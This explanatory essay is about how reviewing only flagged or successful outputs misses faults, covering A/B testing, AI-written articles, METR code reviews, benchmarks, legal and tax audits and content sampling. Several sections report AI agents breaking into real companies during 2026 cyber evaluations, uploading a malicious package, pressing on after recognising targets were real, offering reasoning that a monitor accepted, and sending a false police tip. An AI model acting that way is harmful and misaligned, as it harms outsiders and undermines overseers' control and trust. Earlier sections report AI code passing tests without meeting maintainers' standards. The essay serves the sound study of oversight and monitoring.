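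From 8:01 a.m., orders that some customers had placed for early trading caused an internal system at Knight to send e-mails about rejected orders with the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The rejected orders did no damage themselves, but they pointed to the fault that would soon cause large losses on orders that were accepted.

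Watching completed trades didn't help much. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's $2 million limit, raise an automatic alarm or stop the trading. They also couldn't quickly find the cause, because the account combined positions from several sources.

If the group received hundreds of reject messages on an ordinary morning, these 97 e-mails would not have stood out, and anyone asked to read them all might just have become bored. But Power Peg had been out of use for nine years, so an automatic filter for errors that mentioned retired software would probably have caught the first message, almost an hour and a half before the market opened.

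## Field evidence from published content and software

Publishers and software companies also pick winners from large numbers of trials, but they test on live users instead of past prices. In an A/B test, a website shows one version of a headline, page or feature to randomly chosen visitors and another version to the rest. If the new version does significantly better on a chosen metric, such as clicks or sales, the company keeps it. A reader commenting on *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”* on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog quotes this rule from a post about Airbnb: "we choose the experiments with significant successful results to launch to the product".

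### How much did the winners gain?

Companies often judge what a team has achieved by adding up the measured gains of everything they launched. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018), which grew out of Airbnb's experiments, examined this practice. According to the summary in *MUSE* (2025), Lee and Shen found that a total counting only the significant experiments can overstate the overall impact, and they proposed estimators that remove the bias.

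Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 raise sales by 2% and 900 have no effect. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.71 percentage points, which gives the company an 80% chance of detecting a real 2% gain. It launches every idea whose measured gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 1.4%. On average it launches 80 of the ideas that work and 22.5 of those that don't, so 22% of its launches have no effect.

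Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) calculate in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* that 22% of winning A/B tests are false positives at a typical organisation, where about 10% of ideas succeed. This is higher than the 5% many people expect from the usual significance threshold because, by Bayes' rule, the share also depends on how often ideas succeed. Reported success rates in the industry range from about 8% to 33%. With the same statistical power, the share of false positives would be 26% at the lowest success rate and 6% at the highest.

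The winner's curse also inflates the measured gains. The 80 good ideas appear to raise sales by an average of 2.25% instead of 2%, and the useless ones by an average of 1.67%. The company would calculate a total gain of 218 percentage points, when the true total is 160. If the working ideas raised sales by only 1%, the distortion would be much worse.

| True gain of each working idea | Ideas launched | Share that are useless | Measured total | True total |
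|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 102.5 | 22% | 218 points | 160 points |
| 1% | 51.3 | 44% | 91 points | 29 points |

The difference between the rows matters when a company compares its teams. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), published by Amazon, warns that companies can misallocate resources if they fund product groups by adding up the gains from each group's launches. If the two rows were two groups, the second would appear to have achieved 42% as much as the first, when it had actually achieved 18% as much.

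For one experiment with true effect a, standard error σ and launch threshold b, the expected contribution to the overstatement is

σ φ((b − a) / σ)

where φ is the normal density. The company has to add this up over all 1,000 experiments, since any of them could have crossed the threshold by luck. In the first row of the table, the 900 useless ideas contribute 38 of the 58 excess points and the 100 good ones contribute 20. The Bayesian estimator in the Amazon paper avoids the bias too, but only if the company's assumptions about the spread of true effects are right.

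*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that researchers have defined the size of the winner's curse in different ways. Which definition a company should use depends on what it wants to know. Suppose two headlines have true click rates of 5.0% and 4.8%, and a test measures them at 4.9% and 5.2%. The second headline wins, with a measured rate 0.4 points above its own true rate but only 0.2 points above the true rate of the better headline. An editor forecasting traffic needs the 0.4-point figure. The 0.2-point figure is how far the test overestimated the best click rate available.

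A stricter threshold reduces the share of useless launches but also rejects more good ideas. In the first row, requiring significance at 1% instead of 5% would cut the useless share to 7%, but the company would launch only 59 of the 100 good ideas instead of 80. Another option is to hold out a random half of the visitors in each experiment and measure the winners' gains on that half, though estimates from half the visitors are noisier than estimates from all of them.

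### Clicks now, readers later

Neither remedy helps if the metric leaves out what matters. A headline test typically counts clicks over a few hours. A misleading headline may win by a wide margin, and the result will hold for new visitors, because the headline does attract more clicks. The test does not record whether the headline was accurate or whether the people who clicked came back the following month.

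In a 2015 paper, Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang at Google measured the immediate and later effects of search advertisements. They showed some groups of users more advertisements than others over a long period, then gave every group the same advertisements and compared how often people clicked. Users who had seen more, or worse, advertisements had learned to ignore them. A short test would have recorded the extra revenue and missed the later loss of clicks. Google used the findings to halve the number of advertisements on mobile searches. Headlines could teach readers to distrust a publisher in much the same way, and a test that ends the same day would not detect it.

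### AI-written articles

An article written by AI can look finished and still be wrong. In late 2022 the technology website CNET began publishing personal finance explainers drafted by an AI system. CNET said an editor had reviewed and fact-checked each one. In January 2023 the news site Futurism pointed out that one of them gave the interest earned in a year on a $10,000 deposit at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300.

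CNET then audited all 77 of its AI-assisted articles and corrected 41 of them (53%), although all had passed an editor. Some corrections were small. In a few articles the wording was too close to that of other publishers, and either the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed it. The audit is useful evidence because it included articles nobody had complained about. CNET did not publish a matching audit of articles written by people, so the figure does not show how much worse the AI drafts were.

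On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement with a list of 15 recommended books, ten of which did not exist, including a novel attributed to Isabel Allende. The newspaper had bought the supplement from King Features, a syndication company, and its newsroom had neither written nor reviewed it. Staff had assumed that King Features edited its own material, so they accepted the supplement because of who supplied it. The freelance writer admitted using AI without verifying the results. Readers noticed the invented books and posted about them on social media.

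In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up. The article attributed them to Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer, who saw it and said the words were not his. The site's editor published a note about the retraction and reported that a review of recent work had found no other cases.

Outsiders caught the fault in all three cases, an advantage publishing has over a research loop whose discarded outputs nobody sees. But outsiders find the errors that are easy to recognise. Anyone can check whether a book exists, and people know what they have said. A plausible but wrong sentence about mortgage rates could stay online for years, and CNET found most of its faulty articles only when it looked for them.

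### Code that passes its tests

In software, people often review a proposed change (a pull request) only after it has passed automated tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human judgments.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the tests from the developers' original solutions 38% of the time, without being able to see them. METR's staff then read one attempt per task, 15 in all after exclusions, and judged that none could be added to the project's main code without substantial extra work, including the four that had passed the tests.

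| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests showed a good deal about whether the code worked but almost nothing about the other four faults. METR estimated that the passing changes would need 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on such tasks. Four passing changes are too few to support a general rate. Even if half of all passing changes were good enough to merge, none of the four would be mergeable about one time in sixteen. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

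METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used a much larger sample, drawn from SWE-bench Verified. This is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that determine whether a solution passes. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes meant to solve 95 problems from their three projects. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

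METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes written by people, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Some of the rejections must reflect taste or changed standards, so METR divided the models' results by 0.68. METR's unadjusted figures imply that the maintainers would have merged about 38% of the AI changes that passed the tests. Even after the adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half.

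Disagreements over taste don't explain the whole gap. METR also asked how close each change was to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes were at least 80% of the way there, compared with about 57% of the passing AI changes, according to METR's figures.

The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups. Some changes were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions, some fixed the problem but broke other code, and some did not fix the problem despite passing the tests. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also flagged more of its passing changes for faults in the core function. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

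Parts of the set-up favoured the models. METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests and told them that the changes had passed an automatic check, which may have made them more trusting (automation bias again). However, the maintainers could not run the projects' usual checking tools, and each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise after comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code. Smaller problems probably also help explain why more changes survived than in the 2025 study. The human solutions averaged about 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

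### A scorer built to predict the maintainer's decision

If tests measure only part of what a maintainer wants, one response is to build a better scorer. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by the coding company Cognition. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks, basing them on projects they maintain and spending over 40 hours on each task. Every task has blocking criteria, which a change must meet to be merged. A change that fails any of them scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

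The benchmark uses ordinary tests for some of its criteria. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there cannot detect the fault. Other checks limit how many files and lines the agent may touch, and a language model judges style and design.

One task requires a single function to print all of a program's warnings. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its behaviour would pass, but the code fails the maintainer's criteria. If someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first lines would move.

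Each developer tried to get a deliberately bad solution past the criteria, then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference one to see whether the criteria would wrongly reject it. A separate tool rewrites the tests to allow for harmless differences, such as the name of a function. Few of the scorers in earlier sections had comparable protection against missed successes.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness, such as whether an agent asked to fix a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in a related place. The stricter standard separates models that had looked similar. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models that Cognition lists.

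The best score had risen to 49.1% by 9 November 2026. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 achieved this score in Anthropic's comparison, where GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%. A change that clears every blocking criterion can still lose points on other criteria, so Fable must have cleared all the blocking criteria in at least about half of its attempts. The result can't be compared with METR's because the tasks are much harder and the models are about a year newer.

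Maintainers wrote FrontierCode's criteria in advance, but programs and a language model apply them, and no maintainer reads the changes being scored. FrontierCode is therefore an automated scorer, though a much better one than a set of tests. If a company trained or selected agents on it, someone independent would again need to read the agents' most successful changes. A merge doesn't prove quality either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, often because the audit had uncovered subtle edge cases. In one project, an auditing agent found a security flaw in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

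### The changes that failed

Most of this evidence concerns false successes. In its main analysis, METR assumes the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. The five models made 475 attempts on the 95 problems, and about 210 failed. The maintainers read 31 of those failures, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for one of the 27 (3.7%).

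That is reassuring, but the sample of 27 is small, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 19%. If 3.7% of the 210 failures were good, the tests discarded about 8 good changes. The maintainers would have merged about 99 of the passing changes, so the tests would have passed around 93% of the good ones. At the upper end of the interval, the tests would have discarded 40 good changes and passed only 71%. Both estimates assume that the 31 failures were typical.

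Tests in ordinary projects may reject more valid solutions than those in SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened to remove tests with this fault. Some faulty tests remained after the screening. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an examination of coding benchmarks, explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well.

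A change can also be worth reading even if it is wrong. In METR's 2025 study, all 11 failing changes had faults in their core function. METR's estimates imply that repairing one would take about 48 minutes on average, compared with the 78 minutes per task that the original developers had needed. The repair times are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects, and a developer would also need time to understand the agent's code. Still, a team that deletes every failed attempt unread may be throwing away some half-finished work it could have used.

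The same study shows how a problem found in flagged runs can lead reviewers to read the others. While checking passing changes for cheating, METR discovered that the agent had sometimes found the human developer's solution on GitHub, the public site that hosts the code. METR then read every other run on the affected tasks, found a few more cases, and excluded them all.

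## Incident reports: harm done in runs that nobody read

METR could go back and read the other runs because its study was small. In July 2026 Anthropic faced the same job with 141,006 runs, and it was looking for harm to outsiders instead of cheating. The runs came from tests of how well its Claude models can break into computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how such a test works. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden string of text from another machine on a simulated network. (Security specialists call this "capture the flag", but that flag is the string and has nothing to do with flagged outputs.)

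The model was told that it had no internet access, but some of the machines in tests built by the company Irregular were online. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the connection. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without those filters. The goal was to find the hidden string, so a score based on the string would not reflect a side effect such as a break-in at a real company.

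### Three incidents in six runs

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April.

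Four of the six runs were attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 at a single test. The model had trouble reaching its target, a simulated company, but it could reach a real company with the same name. It broke into the real company in all four runs, and it gained access to several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in a September assessment that the model had also deleted records. In every run, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it continued.

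In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, during a single run. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others on the internet, and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

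Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. PyPI's security system had removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the removal had not alerted Anthropic. A company may never learn that a stranger has read its database, whereas newspaper readers can spot an invented book in a printed list. An operator that waits for complaints will miss much of this kind of harm.

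### The incident that the review missed

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so in July it relied on an AI agent to search the archive. According to Anthropic, the search did not cover the transcripts (full records) of some other runs that had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, the oldest known, from January 2026. In it, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

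Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of helper agents. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, which would usually leave an address in the transcript. But the scan was itself a selective review, triggered by suspicion, and its second stage never examined the other 472 million transcripts. The scan found all four known incidents, but with so few cases the 95% interval for its catch rate extends down to 40%, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. The first stage would also tend to miss runs that did damage without touching the internet, for example by deleting a shared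 dataset.

### Why harm may gather in failing runs

In five of the six runs found in July, the model turned to real systems after it had failed to reach the simulated one. This is to be expected, because a run that is stuck keeps going and takes many more actions than one that finishes by finding the string quickly. The incident runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the Mythos 5 run took about 1,880 actions.

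Suppose half of all runs succeed after 50 actions, the other half give up after 1,000, and each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming an outsider. Then 0.5% of successful runs and 9.5% of failing runs do harm, so 95% of the harmful runs are failures. A reviewer who opened only the successes would see very little of the harm, as in the earlier example where harm was a tenth as common among flagged runs.

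The risk per action probably also rises as a run goes on, because the agent tries the permitted approaches first and eventually uses them up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible, and that cybersecurity tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. If the score depends only on the string, an agent that stops gets the same zero as one that breaks into a stranger's server and finds nothing. The January case also suggests that a model that cannot end a hopeless task has little choice but to continue.

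Early instructions can also have less effect as a run gets longer. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when three of its own turns came in between, and in none without the reminder.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. These rates show that models often leave the permitted scope when nothing inside it works. To show that failure causes the harm, one would need the rate in a matching exercise that the models could solve.

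The real incidents also leave open whether failed runs are more likely to cause harm. Even if all four occurred in runs that never found the string, that would be unremarkable if most runs fail. If 80% of runs fail and failure is unrelated to harm, all four would be failures 41% of the time. The Mythos 5 case is less clear than the others, because the model's plan started from a document inside the exercise and may even have been the intended solution. That run failed, or at least didn't finish, because the session timed out while the model was preparing another package. Someone reading only the successful runs would have had no reason to open it.

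### What the models' explanations were worth

Reading the transcript would not have settled the matter either. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was working in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted that it believed this. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values or judgement. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and partly to recklessness.

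Several experiments led to this change. In one, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original run's actions, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of them.

In another experiment, Anthropic edited the transcript just before the model committed to uploading the package. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

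In a third test, the model was asked whether its actions could do real harm. It acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read.

These experiments used edited versions of a single transcript, and other language models graded most of the answers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The gap between 1% and 79% is probably too large for grading errors to explain. The gap does not prove that the model was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

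Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated and nobody was being harmed. A human reader could make the same mistake, so it is safer to compare the model's explanation with records the model did not write, such as network logs.

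In July, Anthropic also took the research model's decision to stop as a tentative sign that newer models behave more responsibly. When Anthropic later replayed the run from earlier points, the model continued its attack in most cases, so its stopping once was weak evidence of what it would usually do.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers milder cases. In some, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases it has found minimal, and much less serious than that of the break-ins.

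In one case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model landed on a page with details of an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and a form for sending tips to the police. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the opening of its message: "I may have information regarding this case." The model went on to claim that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

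Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news account that quotes the company's report, states that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms. The police said the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, so the harm was small, but Anthropic had not planned on a spam filter as a safeguard.

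Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The break-ins came from runs that were stuck, but this harm came from a run in which the model did what it was asked. It had to invent a task and perform it, and it did so by submitting the form. A scorer that checked only for completion could well have marked the run as a success. Harm can therefore occur in both kinds of run, so reading only the failures would not solve the problem.

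### How long detection took

| Case | Date of event | Date of detection | What led to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR |
| Break-ins by Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July 2026 | A review that followed OpenAI's disclosure |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Anthropic found it in its test logs |
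| Attacks during UK government tests | Under way when detected | 28 July 2026 | Security staff saw unusual data transfers |

Detection can be much faster, as the last case shows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a routine cybersecurity test when its security team noticed unusual amounts or kinds of data leaving its research systems. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10, out of its 43 runs.

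The institute's alarm depended on network traffic, so it worked regardless of the runs' scores or whether anyone read them. It would be less useful for detecting a short message typed into a web form, which looks like ordinary browsing. The institute had deliberately connected this test to the internet, and harm occurred in about one run in 12. In Anthropic's July review the rate was one in 23,500, and a random 1% sample would probably have included none of the six affected runs. An archive can have a low overall rate of harm even if the rate is high in the few tasks where an agent has the means to do harm.

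The delay in telling a victim adds to the delay in finding the incident. Anthropic took three days to notify the companies in July and nine days to notify the Philadelphia police, who learned of the false tip 81 days after the model sent it.

These cases show that agents can harm outsiders in runs that go unexamined for months, but not that success-triggered review was the cause. Anthropic's account doesn't suggest that its staff opened only the high-scoring runs. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, and for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. There is also no comparison group, such as a similar laboratory that read every run and found its incidents sooner.

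The table leaves out every incident that nobody has detected, so its count is too low. The typical delay is probably also longer than in these cases, because an incident from January that someone will find in 2027 is not in the table yet.

### Monitoring since July

Anthropic has since moved much of its checking from after the run to during it. It describes a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In some of its training, Anthropic uses a version modified to keep the model from learning to evade it. The company also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other work its staff do with agents built on its strongest models.

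The outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow similar rules. By default their tests must run without internet access, and the testers must verify this before each test. A monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test. The testers should also confirm that every challenge can be solved, which removes one reason for an agent to look elsewhere. They should write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access may be false, as it was in these tests.

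Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents when the company tried them on it. This is encouraging, but the company built the monitors after seeing those incidents, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of accident. The filters in the released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three July incidents. Those filters already existed, but Anthropic had deliberately left them out of the tests.

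Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic disclosed the milder cases in October and said it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The disclosures prompted the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

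More alarms create more work for the people who answer them. Anthropic had this problem before the incidents, when it was checking the tasks it trains its models on. By spring 2026 it was producing new tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one the automatic checks flagged as faulty. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. It found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training longer than necessary. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and trying to make the warnings more precise.

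## Audits of outputs that were never flagged

More precise warnings save reviewers' time, but they don't show reviewers what the monitor let through. Lawyers, tax authorities and social media companies had this problem long before AI agents existed. They all use machines to filter far more material than people can read, and they measure what the filter drops by having people check a random sample of it.

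### Elusion tests in lawsuits

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over documents that are relevant to the other side's requests. Lawyers often search a large collection of e-mails by keyword and read only the hits. The null set is everything the search did not return, plus every hit the lawyers judged irrelevant. In an elusion test, the lawyers read a random sample of the null set. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant, and multiplying it by the size of the null set gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the lawyers missed.

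Suppose a search of 100,000 documents finds 1,000 relevant ones and leaves a null set of 99,000. Lawyers read 2,400 of these and find 12 that are relevant, an elusion rate of 0.5%. The search has therefore missed about 495 relevant documents, a third of the total, even though 0.5% sounds excellent. If only 1% of a collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing has an elusion rate of 1%. That would pass the 2% benchmark that Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* gives as an example of what the two sides might agree on.

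Favro was the special master, a court-appointed referee, in a patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL. Deal Genius read 2,397 documents from its null set and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. In a July 2023 order, Favro applied that rate to the full null set, which by then held 662,502 documents, and estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% interval for that estimate is wide, from about 70 to 2,000.

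Two months before the order, Deal Genius had run another search term at O2COOL's request and found 28 documents in the null set, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. The sample covered only 0.4% of the null set, so it had about an 89% chance of containing none of the 28. Finding 28 relevant documents is also consistent with an estimate of 530. Favro nevertheless took the discovery as a reason to doubt the test. Favro's argument about the percentage was better. Deal Genius had loaded two people's entire mailboxes, including potentially hundreds of thousands of e-mails that nobody had asked for, and these lower the elusion rate without reducing the number of documents missed. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review 50 more documents that another search term had turned up.

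An elusion test also relies on the lawyers' judgement of the documents they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that testing the null set alone can overestimate the share of relevant documents found. It recommends also sampling the documents that lawyers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant. If lawyers had wrongly marked a fifth of the 1,000 "relevant" documents in the example, the search would have found 62% of the relevant documents, not 67%. Courts can require checks like these in advance. According to eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025), lawyers often cite a January 2018 order in that case as a model.

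### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most of the returns it audits because something about them suggests unpaid tax. Its National Research Program instead audits a random sample of individual returns, almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that these research audits made up about 2% of all audits of 2014 returns.

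Because the sample represents all individual taxpayers, the IRS can use it to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. *Tax Gap* (2024), by Congress's auditors at GAO, gives the results for 2014 to 2016. Taxpayers misreported about 1% of income when employers or banks also reported most of it to the IRS, and about 55% when there was little or no such reporting. Among people who reported income from a one-owner business, about 65% understated it, by an average of $13,500, while 7.5% overstated it, by an average of $3,500. Targeted audits could not have produced these shares, because the IRS picks returns that look wrong and has little reason to seek out people who paid too much.

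Random audits can also show what a different selection rule would find. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS does not record race. Part of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The targeted audits could not show whether another rule would have done better, because nobody knew what audits of the remaining returns would have found. This is another case of the selective labels problem.

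The existing rule for selecting tax returns to audit concentrated on wrongly claimed credits. The researchers used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other rules. Choosing returns by total underreported tax would have detected more unpaid tax and audited Black claimants at lower rates than other claimants. A team with a random sample of its unflagged runs could test a new scorer in the same way, including on outputs the old scorer rejected.

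Examiners can miss evasion even when returns are selected at random. To correct for this, the IRS compares its examiners and estimates what the best of them would have found on every return. This adjustment raises the estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. GAO found that the IRS had not investigated why examiners miss so much, or how much of the adjustment reflects flaws in the method. The adjustment also leaves out any kind of evasion that no examiner can detect. The study *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* found that the random audits of 2006 to 2013 missed sophisticated evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose owners pay the tax on the profits.

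The audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong, which reading an agent's log does not. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), which speaks for taxpayers within the IRS, describes honest taxpayers in the sample as "guinea pigs" who lose time and money and may suffer stress. The IRS has cut the sample from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 3,400 for 2016, citing its declining resources, and expects about 4,000 a year from now on. It has also begun to choose the sample with AI. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, reports that for 2019 the IRS picked 4,000 returns this way and 4,000 by its traditional method, which allows a comparison.

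### Sampling what people see

Of the hate speech Facebook removed in 2021, its own systems found more than 97% before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) conceded that this figure doesn't show what the systems miss. The calculation excludes hate speech that nobody catches, so the figure could stay at 97% however much remained on the site.

Large platforms therefore also estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to content breaking their rules. They draw a random sample of views and have the content labelled, whether or not it was flagged. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The most recent figures below come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and, for YouTube, Google's *Transparency Report*.

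| Content | Period | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content on Facebook | April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content on Instagram | April–June 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook | April–June 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| All rule-breaking videos on YouTube, except spam | October–December 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |

YouTube's rate had been between 0.63% and 0.72% in late 2017. Such trends are meaningful only if the rules and the reviewers stay the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from about 0.07% to 0.10%, to better training and procedures for the people who label the sample. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 after the company tightened its gambling policy, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

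Counting views gives a post seen by a million people a million times the weight of a post seen by one. This suits a company that wants to know what its users experience. A team auditing agents might similarly give more weight to runs with live credentials, where an accident could do more damage.

### How many runs to read

Even an audit that finds nothing wrong limits how common a fault can be. If a share p of runs is harmful, the probability that n randomly chosen runs are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

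n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate after n readings that find nothing, because at any higher rate, n readings would find at least one case more than 95% of the time.

| Runs read, all harmless | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Reading time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 3.2% | 24 hours |
| 600 | 0.5% | 150 hours |
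| 3,000 | 0.1% | 750 hours |
| 60,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 | 15,000 hours |

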